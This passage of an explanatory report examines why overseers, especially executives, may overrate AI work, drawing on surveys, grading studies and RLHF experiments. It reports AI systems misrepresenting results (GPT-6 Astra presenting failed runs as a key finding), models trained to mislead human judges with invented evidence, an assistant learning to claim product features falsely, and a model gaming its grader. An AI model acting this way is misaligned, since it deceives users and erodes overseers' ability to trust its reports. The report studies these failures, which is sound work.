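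Noise in the first scores would not by itself explain the results. If those scores were pure noise, all 43 ideas would be expected to move towards their common starting average of about 5.5, so the human ideas would gain 0.65 points and the AI ideas would lose 0.52. In fact, the human ideas gained nothing and the AI ideas lost 1.88. If the second panel was also about a point stricter with everything, both groups should have ended up at around 4.4. The final scores of 4.78 for human ideas and 4.13 for AI ideas are compatible with that, given how few ideas there were. But the first panel would then have systematically preferred the AI proposals for qualities that had no bearing on how the ideas turned out, and so would still have overrated AI ideas relative to human ones.

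Regression to the mean better describes what happened to individual ideas. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For AI ideas' excitement scores, it was −0.32, so the ideas that looked more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting afterwards, though with 24 ideas this may be chance. Experts who read a proposal were thus poor at predicting which ideas would succeed, whether an AI or a human had written them.

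The change of reviewers is unlikely to explain the larger drop in scores for AI ideas. The two panels came from a similar population, and at least a dozen people served on both. If the second panel was stricter, it was presumably stricter with human ideas as well, so subtracting the drop for human ideas removes that effect. It would not correct for a shared feature of AI ideas that only the second panel disliked.

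Changes made while carrying out the ideas don't seem to explain why AI ideas lost more effectiveness than human ones. The researchers who carried them out made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human idea, all to experimental details. In six AI ideas and no human ones, they replaced planned human judges with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One proposal had won praise for its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for not having human judges. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the extra drop in effectiveness for AI ideas was 1.87 points, slightly larger than with the six included.

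A difference in effort is harder to rule out as an explanation for the AI ideas' weaker results. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. However, reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for how faithfully the projects followed the original ideas. The ideas themselves may also have caused the difference in hours, for instance if some AI methods failed early and left little to follow up.

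Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Si and colleagues stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the details of the method. Excluding a bad idea makes the remaining ideas from the same source look better.

### Ideas from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. A current model working as an agent can look up whether a dataset exists and might run a small trial before proposing an idea, so the drop could be smaller today. All the ideas were also about prompting, which is easy to test, and the drop could be different in fields where experiments take years. Measuring the drop for newer models would require people, or perhaps reliable research agents, to carry out those models' ideas alongside human ones.

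Newer models' ideas may have a weakness that no reviewer could find by reading one proposal. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier studies that probably led to each. They gave the titles and summaries of those studies to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed.

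Across the nine models, 47% to 64% of ideas started from the observation that existing lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The models also proposed combining or unifying existing approaches in 23% to 39% of their ideas, compared with 5% of the human ideas.

Individually, the best AI ideas do not seem generic. The classifying model rated each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified the problem holding a field back. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas averaged 2.60, and those in the human papers averaged 2.56. A research director who read one proposal from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might rate it correctly but still overrate the model as a source of ideas, because its next twenty proposals could be variations on the same approach.

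This comparison probably makes the models look narrower than they are. The models were told to find gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas had all led to publication, and the researchers could reframe them after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues did not have the models' ideas carried out, so the study provides no evidence on how well those ideas would work.

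### Research work graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch graded six models' work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

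Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain these percentages in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covers an earlier round. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on a checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. They warn that models scoring 65% may not be two-thirds of the way to that point, because the items they meet may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

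In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low in a small experiment on other language models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusions would have believed this finding, because catching the mistake required looking at the settings or asking why so many answers were missing.

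The index was a poor guide to the hand-graded scores in both rounds. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but both models scored 65% on the hand-graded work. That round had only 11 tasks, so changing one task from complete failure to complete success would raise a model's average by 9 points. If the November round was of similar size, two or three tasks could account for most of the 17-point gap. The ranking of the two models would then be less certain than the finding that neither was ready to work unsupervised.

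Even that finding is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that leaves out tasks AI can already do will tend to understate what AI can do. The checklist is also strict, and employees' first drafts might not meet every item on it either, just as some of the old human code did not satisfy METR's maintainers. Without scores for employees' drafts, Epoch's results can show that a high benchmark rank overstates how ready a model is, but not how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

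### When the experts' answer is wrong

In theoretical physics, closer checking made AI work look better. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields such as fluid flow, quantum matter and gravity. The typical problem applies known techniques to a new case and would take a leading expert about a day or less. Every answer could be reduced to hard-to-guess numbers, so the researchers could compare an agent's final answer with the expert's without judging the agent's style or reasoning.

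GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search, at first seemed to have failed several problems. The researchers went back to the experts who had supplied these problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The one problem it failed, which no agent solved, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and relied on a loose reading of the problem's wording.

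Not every model looked better on closer inspection. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and some of its mistakes were easy to miss. In one, it used the starting conditions from a relevant published paper instead of those given in the problem. A reader who recognised the paper might have found the calculation more convincing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34, made some cruder errors, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem.

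The physics results are consistent with Epoch's less favourable ones. A calculation with one right answer comes late in a research project, after someone has decided what is worth calculating. Chandra and colleagues write that, in their experience, current agents are not good at choosing interesting problems or at switching to a more tractable question when the original proves too hard. They have not measured this, but it fits Epoch's results, in which models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment.

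The corrected answers also show how errors in an expert reference can make an accurate overseer seem to overrate AI. Suppose a laboratory director had predicted that GPT-6 Astra would solve 49 of the 50 problems. That prediction would have seemed several problems too high when checked against the experts' original solutions, but it would have matched the score under the corrected ones exactly.

This matters more as AI improves. In a made-up example, experts' reference answers are wrong 8% of the time, the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, and the two never arrive at the same wrong answer. If the AI is wrong on 40% of problems, then

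share of disagreements where the AI is right = (0.60 × 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.60 × 0.92) ≈ 11%

If the AI is wrong on only 2%, the share becomes

(0.98 × 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.98 × 0.92) ≈ 80%

Someone who always sides with the expert is usually right with the weaker AI, but with the stronger one they reject correct work four times out of five.

Rechecking only the disagreements misses errors that the expert and the AI share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools on their problems, so shared errors are possible, though both sides would have had to arrive at the same wrong number. An evaluator who wants an unbiased score also has to recheck a random sample of the answers where the AI and the expert agree.

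Reviews of executed research ideas are also an imperfect reference. Each review judges one researcher's attempt to carry out an idea, and reviewers spent an average of about 50 minutes on it. A good idea can fail because its first implementation was poor, so a low score is weak evidence against any single idea. The average drop in scores is more reliable, because implementation problems could explain the larger drop for AI ideas only if such problems were more common among them.

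## Do managers and executives rate AI work higher than the people doing it?

The reviewers in the research studies read whole proposals, papers or code. Executives usually see much less of their organisation's AI work, and in several surveys they rate it higher than their staff do. But most of these surveys ask for opinions of AI in general, and nobody checks the answers. When economists asked executives and employees the same questions about AI's results so far, US executives reported slightly smaller gains than US employees. In an experiment where people of different ranks reviewed the same proposal, polished presentation misled junior staff more than managers.

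### Surveys that find a gap

Asana, which sells software for managing work, surveyed 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers in Australia in July and August 2026. It asked how well their organisations use AI and get measurable results from it. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that executives gave their organisations 75.2 out of 100 and workers gave 58.2. *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a gap of 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones.

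Executives in large organisations are probably further from the daily work, so we would expect a wider gap there if distance raises ratings. Executives may also overestimate how much they see. In the same survey, 61% of them said that leadership had full visibility into how teams use AI, and only 36% of workers agreed. But executives' answers weren't more positive on every question. They were more likely than workers to say that staff use AI tools without approval (72%, compared with about half).

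Asana sampled executives and workers separately, so they mostly came from different organisations, which could explain some of the gap between their scores. In a made-up example, everyone at firm A scores its use of AI at 80 and everyone at firm B scores theirs at 50. If 80% of the executives surveyed but only 30% of the workers come from firm A, and the rest come from firm B, the executives average 74 and the workers 59, even though executives and workers at each firm agree. A real imbalance would probably be smaller. Asana also had no outside measurement to compare the scores with, so the workers could be too harsh rather than the executives too generous.

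Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. Executives were also more than twice as likely as workers to favour AI over advice from a knowledgeable colleague, according to *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026). Managers are usually closer to the work than executives, so if trust rose steadily with distance, the managers' figure should have been between those of the other two groups. It was 2 points higher than the executives' figure, but with 503 executives in the sample, that difference could easily be chance.

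Reported time savings rise with rank in a survey of 11,749 people by the consulting firm BCG. Among people who use AI at least several times a week, BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline office employees save a full workday or more each week. In a survey of 5,000 knowledge workers at large firms by the training and measurement company Section, 40% of non-managers said AI saved them no time at all, while very few executives said the same, according to Futurism. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) found that executives overwhelmingly thought their company had a clear AI strategy and widespread adoption, while the rest of the workforce disagreed.

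### What the answers measure

None of these surveys had people of different ranks rate the same piece of work. A third of the executives in Charter's survey trust AI over their own judgment, but whether that is a mistake depends on the question and how well they could answer it themselves. An executive who needs the gist of an unfamiliar tax rule may be right to prefer an AI system's answer to their own guess, but an accountant who has applied that rule for years may be right to trust their own judgment.

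Brian Elliott, who co-led the Charter survey, offers a similar explanation in Batchelder (2026), *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*. He says AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers that leaders often need, while workers deal with specifics, where its gaps show. BCG's respondents were also describing their own work. Leaders who say they save a day a week on emails and reports are not rating their staff's AI work, and they may be wrong about the time saved, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were.

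Charter's executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI output that they doubted, even though more of them said they usually or always checked it (81%, compared with 71%). Someone who uses an answer they doubt is taking a risk rather than overrating the answer. Elliott thinks executives take this risk more readily because they are less likely to lose their job over a mistake. Both behaviours may leave the organisation with a wrong answer, but showing executives more of the details would not help much if they already suspect a problem.

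Leaders may also benefit more from AI. In BCG's survey, 93% of leaders used it regularly, compared with 74% of frontline employees. The time-saving figures cover only regular users, but leaders in that group may still use AI more often or have better tools.

Both groups have reasons to bias their answers. Executives often chose the AI strategy they are rating, and Charter reports that 74% of chief executives say they could lose their jobs without measurable AI gains by the end of 2027. Employees may fear that AI will replace them, which would give them little reason to praise it. Peck writes that in interviews accompanying the Charter survey, researchers noticed that as workers got better with AI, they increasingly realised how much could be done without them.

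On one question, employees are the natural reference. Charter describes research by BCG and Columbia Business School in which 76% of executives thought employees were enthusiastic about AI, compared with 31% of employees without management duties. Suppose an executive means by this that at least half of their own employees are enthusiastic, and that all the firms are the same size. For all those executives to be right, the share of enthusiastic employees would have to be at least

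0.76 × 50% = 38%

Only 31% agreed, so some executives were probably too optimistic, but about their employees' mood rather than the quality of any AI work.

Asana, BCG and Section each sell help with the problem they surveyed people about, and apparently paid for the surveys themselves. BCG sells strategy advice, and its report's subtitle is "Strategy Matters More Than Tools". eMarketer's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026) describes Section as an AI benchmarking and measurement platform. A commercial interest can influence what a company asks and which results it publicises, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Neither Peck nor Batchelder names an outside sponsor for Charter's survey.

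### Executives who saw almost no effect

Economists working with central banks got much less enthusiastic answers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the work. 89% of the executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment.

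These executives seem very different from the leaders in BCG's survey. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at work at all. To save eight hours with 1.5 hours of use, someone would have to do 9.5 hours' work in that time, more than six times the normal speed. BCG published its results some months later, but growth in AI use is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

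Recruitment may explain some of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys aimed at executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate make up as much as 80% of respondents. The US and UK panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. Asana found its respondents through Dynata, a commercial survey panel. This doesn't show that they lied about their jobs, but a gap between executives and workers is reliable only if respondents reported their jobs accurately.

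Yotzov and colleagues also asked about 3,000 US employees the same questions. Respondents chose one of five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. To average the answers, the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

| Effect of AI on the employer | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Employment, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
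| Productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Employment, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |
| Total output, next three years | +1.06% | +1.37% |

Employees reported about twice the past productivity gain that executives did. Both figures are tiny, and the two surveys recruited people in different ways, so this is weak evidence that employees overrate AI. But if higher rank always came with a higher opinion of AI's results, we would expect executives to report the larger gain.

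The executives may have had better information about what the question asked. They see the firm's sales and staff numbers, whereas most employees don't and may answer from their experience of finishing tasks faster. This fits METR's advice to ask managers about the value of AI. It also fits another finding from Atlassian, a maker of team software. *The hidden AI tax nobody is talking about but everyone feels* reports that 89% of executives say AI makes people faster, but only 6% can point to a real return on investment.

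Other executives do report larger gains. Finance chiefs surveyed by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks credited AI investment with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 alone, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Part of the difference may come from Yotzov and colleagues' method, which would count a 40% gain as 7.5%. If a few firms gained a great deal, that method would miss most of their gains.

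### Optimism about the future

Across the four countries, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen so far. This forecast doesn't show that they overrate the work AI has already done, because an executive can believe that AI has achieved nothing yet and still expect better models, or better use of them, to change that. The forecast can't be checked until about the end of 2028.

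Executives in these panels have some track record as forecasters. In one set of results, when one firm's executive forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another's, actual growth was on average about 5 points higher. The forecasts were informative but overstated the differences between firms. These forecasts also concerned ordinary business conditions, which are easier to predict than the effects of a new technology.

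Which group is more optimistic depends on the question. US executives expected larger productivity gains than employees did, but they also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while employees expected it to add some. With both effects combined, employees expected a larger increase in total output than executives did.

Some surveys mix hopes for AI with its results. Asana's score, for example, includes how ready an organisation is for AI agents. Charter found that 85% of executives and 56% of employees were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's impact on their organisation, which is weak evidence of how either group would judge a finished piece of work. Optimism could make executives see gains in current work that aren't there, but none of these surveys tested for that.

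### Different ranks reviewing the same proposal

In an experiment, Atlassian asked 903 knowledge workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing the number of requests to an IT support team. The proposal contained two planted flaws. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests. Atlassian randomly gave each reviewer a rough version, a version that AI had polished, or a polished version labelled as an early draft.

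Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second than reviewers of the rough one. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, and 2.5 times as likely to consider the proposal highly finalised. They had not skimmed it, since they spent 62% more time on it. They also read 31% more slowly. If that means 31% fewer words per minute, the polished version must have been about 12% longer:

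1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12

So the extra words may have hidden the flaws, as well as the professional appearance.

AI polish made no meaningful difference to how often managers or people aged 46 and over noticed the flaws. Entry-level employees and people under 30 noticed them much less often when the proposal was polished. This is the most direct test of role among these studies, because people of different ranks reviewed the same proposal in full and the researchers knew its flaws. In the surveys, an executive and an employee could give different answers because they had different work in mind.

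Even so, the experiment can't isolate the effect of rank. Managers tend to be older and to have read more proposals, and they are used to asking how a project will reach its users and how to tell whether it worked. Their advantage may come from that expertise, and they might do no better than junior staff at spotting the copied tax calculation in the billing program.

The result also shows why stated trust is a poor guide to who will accept flawed work. Charter's rank-and-file employees were less inclined than managers to trust AI over their own judgment. Batchelder cites a Gallup survey in which 69% of Gen Z workers said they trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. Yet in Atlassian's experiment, the polish misled young and junior reviewers most. People who are generally suspicious of AI may still accept a flawed document if it looks finished.

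Atlassian published the results in a short article that omits much of what a reader would need to judge them. Atlassian doesn't report the share of reviewers who found each flaw, so a drop of 22% could mean a fall from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to 7.8%. It also doesn't report how many managers took part. If 100 managers reviewed each version and half of those with the rough draft found the flaw, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points, so a drop from 50% to 39% could easily go undetected. To show that managers are less swayed by polish, Atlassian would also need to compare the size of their drop with that of junior staff, which it doesn't do.

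A language model sorted the reviewers' written answers, and the article doesn't report how accurate the sorting was. The experiment also had no version polished by a human editor, so it can't show whether AI polish hides flaws better than good human editing does. It tested AI only as an editor, not as the source of the proposal's ideas.

The "early draft" label made reviewers as willing to criticise the polished proposal as the rough one, and cut the share who thought it highly finalised from 37% to 21%. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removed the effect of polish, but gives no figures for how many flaws these reviewers found. The labelled version also explicitly asked for feedback, which may explain part of the change. The label also can't honestly be used on work that reaches an overseer for final approval.

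### Is it rank, or what managers read?

In Atlassian's experiment, polish misled managers less than junior staff, the opposite of what we would expect if rank itself made people too generous. The experiment is too weak to show that managers are better reviewers, but it gives no sign that they are worse. If managers overrate AI work, a more plausible reason is what they usually read. Atlassian's *The AI Collaboration Index* (2025) reports that upper management was 5.6 times as likely to say that AI had dramatically improved their teams' ability to solve complex problems, and suggests that people closer to daily operations are more aware of AI's limits.

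As an example of how this can happen, Elliott told Peck that some technology executives use AI to build a prototype over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly. These executives have used AI themselves, but only for the fast part, and haven't seen the complicated work that follows. A junior employee who had only built the prototype might well expect the same.

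None of these studies gave people of the same rank different amounts to read, so the explanation remains untested. It also can't account for the whole pattern. Charter's managers were as trusting as its executives, though they presumably saw more of the work. Some of the difference between these two groups and other employees probably exists because managers and executives have different tasks and less to lose.

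## Why would seeing less make a rating higher and not just less accurate?

People who see little of a piece of work should misjudge it more often, but it isn't obvious why they should mostly overrate it. Some evidence suggests they do. For example, reviewers' scores for AI research ideas fell much further than scores for human ideas once other researchers had carried the ideas out. Missing information can produce this pattern, but usually only in combination with the judge's habits or the way someone chose the work.

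### Visible polish and hidden defects

Suppose every judge sees the surface quality of a piece of work and takes off one point for each defect they notice:

rating = surface quality − defects noticed

A report's true value is its surface quality minus one point for every defect, including the ones the judge missed. In a made-up example, an AI-written report has a surface quality of 8 and four defects, and a human-written report has a surface quality of 6 and one defect.

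| | AI report | Human report |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from a judge who notices 25% of defects | 7 | 5.75 |
| Average rating from a judge who notices 75% of defects | 5 | 5.25 |
| True value | 4 | 5 |

The more distant judge puts the AI report ahead by 1.25 points. The closer judge puts the human report slightly ahead, which is the right order. The ranking flips when a judge notices two-thirds of the defects. If q is the share that a judge notices, then

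overrating = (1 − q) × number of defects

At 25%, the judge overrates the AI report by 3 points and the human report by 0.75, a difference of 2.25 points. The judge misses the same share of defects in both reports, so the difference doesn't come from a bias towards AI. The AI report gains more because it has more defects to miss.

An overseer could plausibly notice only a quarter of the defects. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions caught only about half of the wrong ones, even though they had just a short function and a one-line check to read.

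How much a judge misses also depends on where the defects are. *Do not disrespect the fractal* (2025), a programmer's blog post, argues that software has no clear boundary between large design decisions and small coding decisions. Quality depends on decisions at every level, and decisions at one level often affect those above and below. According to the post, nobody can check the small decisions from a view of the whole, because people come to understand the problem by making them. In the billing program, an architecture diagram would look the same with or without the copied tax calculation, so an architect who studied only the diagram would miss the defect.

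The post is an opinion and offers no measurements. It gives more support to the claim that seeing less makes ratings less accurate than to the claim that it makes them higher, since someone who sees only the architecture misses good small decisions as well as bad ones. The post's objection also covers human teams in which senior engineers design a system and leave the coding to less skilled colleagues.

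### Why don't judges allow for what they miss?

The model assumes that judges act as if the defects they notice are the only ones. A judge who knew that they notice one defect in four could instead multiply the number they find by four. With the AI report, they would find no defects about 32% of the time and rate it 8, find one about 42% of the time and rate it 4, and find two about 21% of the time and rate it 0. The ratings would often be far off, but they would average exactly 4, the true value.

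Hidden defects alone explain why distant judges are less accurate, but not why they are too generous. Judges overrate the work only if they also allow too little for the defects they can't see. They may think they notice more than they do, or they may expect AI work to have as few hidden defects as the work they are used to.

The second mistake would affect AI work in particular. Imagine a judge who notices 25% of defects and has learned from years of reading human reports that they typically miss 0.75 of a defect. They take off another 0.75 points every time. This makes their average rating of the human report exactly right:

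human report: 5.75 − 0.75 = 5

AI report: 7 − 0.75 = 6.25

The judge still rates the AI report 2.25 points too high. Experience has eliminated the judge's overrating of human work but has not reduced the extra overrating of AI work.

### Polish as a sign of care

In human work, polish usually takes effort. Someone who has corrected every comma in a report has probably read it several times, with several chances to notice a wrong figure. A language model can write equally smooth prose whether the figure is right or wrong. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a similar point about explanations. When a human expert fluently explains why a solution works, people take this as evidence that the expert understands the subject, but an AI system may be just as fluent without the competence that normally goes with fluency.

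A scholar who cites a paper has usually found it, so a page full of references suggests some research. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that readers can tell whether an answer is really sourced or only looks sourced only by checking, which takes a lot of work.

People plausibly carry habits from human work over to AI, but the evidence is thin. Lack (2026) argues in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people mistake the form of language for understanding and then defer to AI, but describes the evidence for this deference as anecdotal. In Atlassian's experiment, polish misled mainly the young and junior reviewers, who had spent the least time reading human work. If such a habit were the main cause, we might expect it to be strongest in the most experienced people, unless their expertise made up for it.

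Other results also count against the idea that raters simply prefer polish. The law professors did not favor answers for being readable or confidently worded, and trained writers disliked the smooth default style of AI prose that general readers tended to prefer. Presumably, some of those writers had seen enough of it to stop treating it as a sign of good writing.

A habit like this should fade when people discover that polished AI work was wrong, but distance can keep them from finding out. The maintainer of the billing program learns about the copied calculation when the wrong invoices go out. The executive who saw "fault fixed" on a status page may hear about a billing problem a year later and have no way to connect it to that change. The executive's habit could therefore last much longer than the maintainer's, even if both started with the same one. Researchers could test this by giving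 maintainers and executives polished work with known defects and checking whether experience of AI failures, rather than years on the job, predicts who allows for them.

### Choosing the work that people rate highly

Ratings can also be too high because someone used them to choose the work. A rating reflects both true quality and error, so the work with the highest ratings tends to have errors in its favour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this idea to explain why training a model to score well on an imperfect measure improves it less than its scores suggest.

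If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the size of the effect is easy to calculate. With ratings and quality measured from their averages,

expected quality = rating × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

When rating error varies as much as quality does, an output rated 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point above it in quality. When the error has three times the variance of quality, the output is on average only 0.5 points above the mean.

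Seeing less can make ratings higher when an overseer picks the best-looking of several drafts. Suppose a manager asks an AI system for ten drafts and picks the one that looks best. The errors in the manager's ratings have the same variance as the drafts' quality if the manager reads closely, and three times that variance if the manager skims. The table shows the average result for the winning draft, in standard deviations of quality.

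| | Close reader | Skimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the chosen draft, above average | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| True quality of the chosen draft, above average | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Overrating | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The manager who skims chooses a worse draft than the other manager does but rates it more highly, even though neither overrates the average draft. The same would happen with ten human drafts, but few managers can ask for that many. A manager who knew the formula could correct for the effect by lowering the chosen draft's rating.

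If a second judge rates the chosen draft, and their errors are unrelated to the manager's, they will on average rate it correctly. Selection can mislead the second judge only if both judges make the same kinds of mistake, such as being impressed by a confident tone.

Training on human ratings selects for these shared mistakes. Much of the error in individual ratings is probably noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people rating AI conversations used the entire scale to score identical content, and suggests that raters may have no real preference about things like routine greetings. The reward model, the part of RLHF that learns to predict people's scores, can average out much of this noise because it learns from many raters, but it can't average out a mistake that most of them make.

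Agreement with the user is one example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy these preferences sometimes made them less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

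If the ratings' only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, harder selection would still improve quality, though more slowly than the ratings suggest. In practice, quality can fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes simulations in which one fixed model stood in for human judgment and a second was trained to imitate it. As a language model trained on the second model's ratings moved further from its starting point, true quality first rose and then declined, presumably because the language model had reached unusual answers that the second model rated inaccurately.

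### Does training teach models to fool their raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. They trained two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories or articles and argue for its answer, and the other to write short programs. People then judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 people judging the arguments had three minutes for each one, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The ten students judging the programs had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests.

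The training made people approve more answers but barely made the answers more correct. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one trained on similar tasks and one on general preferences between chatbots. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, they looked only at items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers caught before | Wrong answers caught after |
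|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

In terms of the defect model, training had lowered q, the share of defects that people notice. Added polish doesn't fully explain the drop, because the programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones now passed the three to five simple tests that the students tended to write. The arguments became more consistent, and their made-up evidence became more convincing. One judge explained approving a wrong answer by writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had invented those statistics.

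The students were not careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. When they accepted a wrong program, they mostly said they were 75% rather than 100% confident. Wen and colleagues think the students knew the problems were hard. So people can partly allow for hidden defects and still approve too much.

The experiment has serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they had little basis for rewarding correct answers. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off, and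 a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model raising its reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human part of the study, the training on programs or the training with the task-specific reward. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think Wen and colleagues' figures are probably much too high for ordinary training.

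The original experiment may show what happens when the grader sees too little, rather than what ordinary training does. A reward model that hasn't seen the passage can only reward arguments that sound right, and a language model that hasn't seen it either can earn a high score only by sounding right. An overseer who scores an agent's work from its summary is in a similar position to that reward model. But the agent, unlike that language model, usually has the information it needs to do the work properly, and Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

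In a later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop in which the customer could see only the price of each product. The assistant was told that a product had the feature the customer wanted, told that it didn't, or given no information about it. After a small model, Llama-3-8b, was trained for immediate user satisfaction, the share of its answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the feature was missing. When the assistant had no information, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

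If the three situations are equally common, the share of positive claims that the assistant had the facts to support fell from

87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) ≈ 73%

to

97.8 ÷ (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9) ≈ 39%

Separate questions about the same features showed that the model still had much of the information it no longer used in its answers, so it had not simply become confused about the products. This is better evidence than Wen and colleagues' that a model can learn to please people who can't check, even when it has the facts to answer honestly. But the model is small and old, and the training rewarded customers' satisfaction at the moment of the answer, when they were easier to fool than they would have been after a week with the product.

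Checking a small share of answers may be enough to keep ratings from becoming inflated. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model graded answers during training. After a long period of improvement, accuracy collapsed while the grades kept rising, because the model being trained had found ways to get wrong answers approved. Including known correct answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. The grader was a machine, so the result may not carry over to human raters.

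Human workers also learn to please the people who rate them, so training explains why AI work is overrated more than human work only if it selects for shared mistakes more strongly than a human career does. That seems plausible, since a model can go through far more rounds of feedback than any employee, but none of these experiments compared the two.

### Do people think they understand more than they do?

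Some judges think they notice more than they do, possibly because of the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate how well they can explain how something works. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores.

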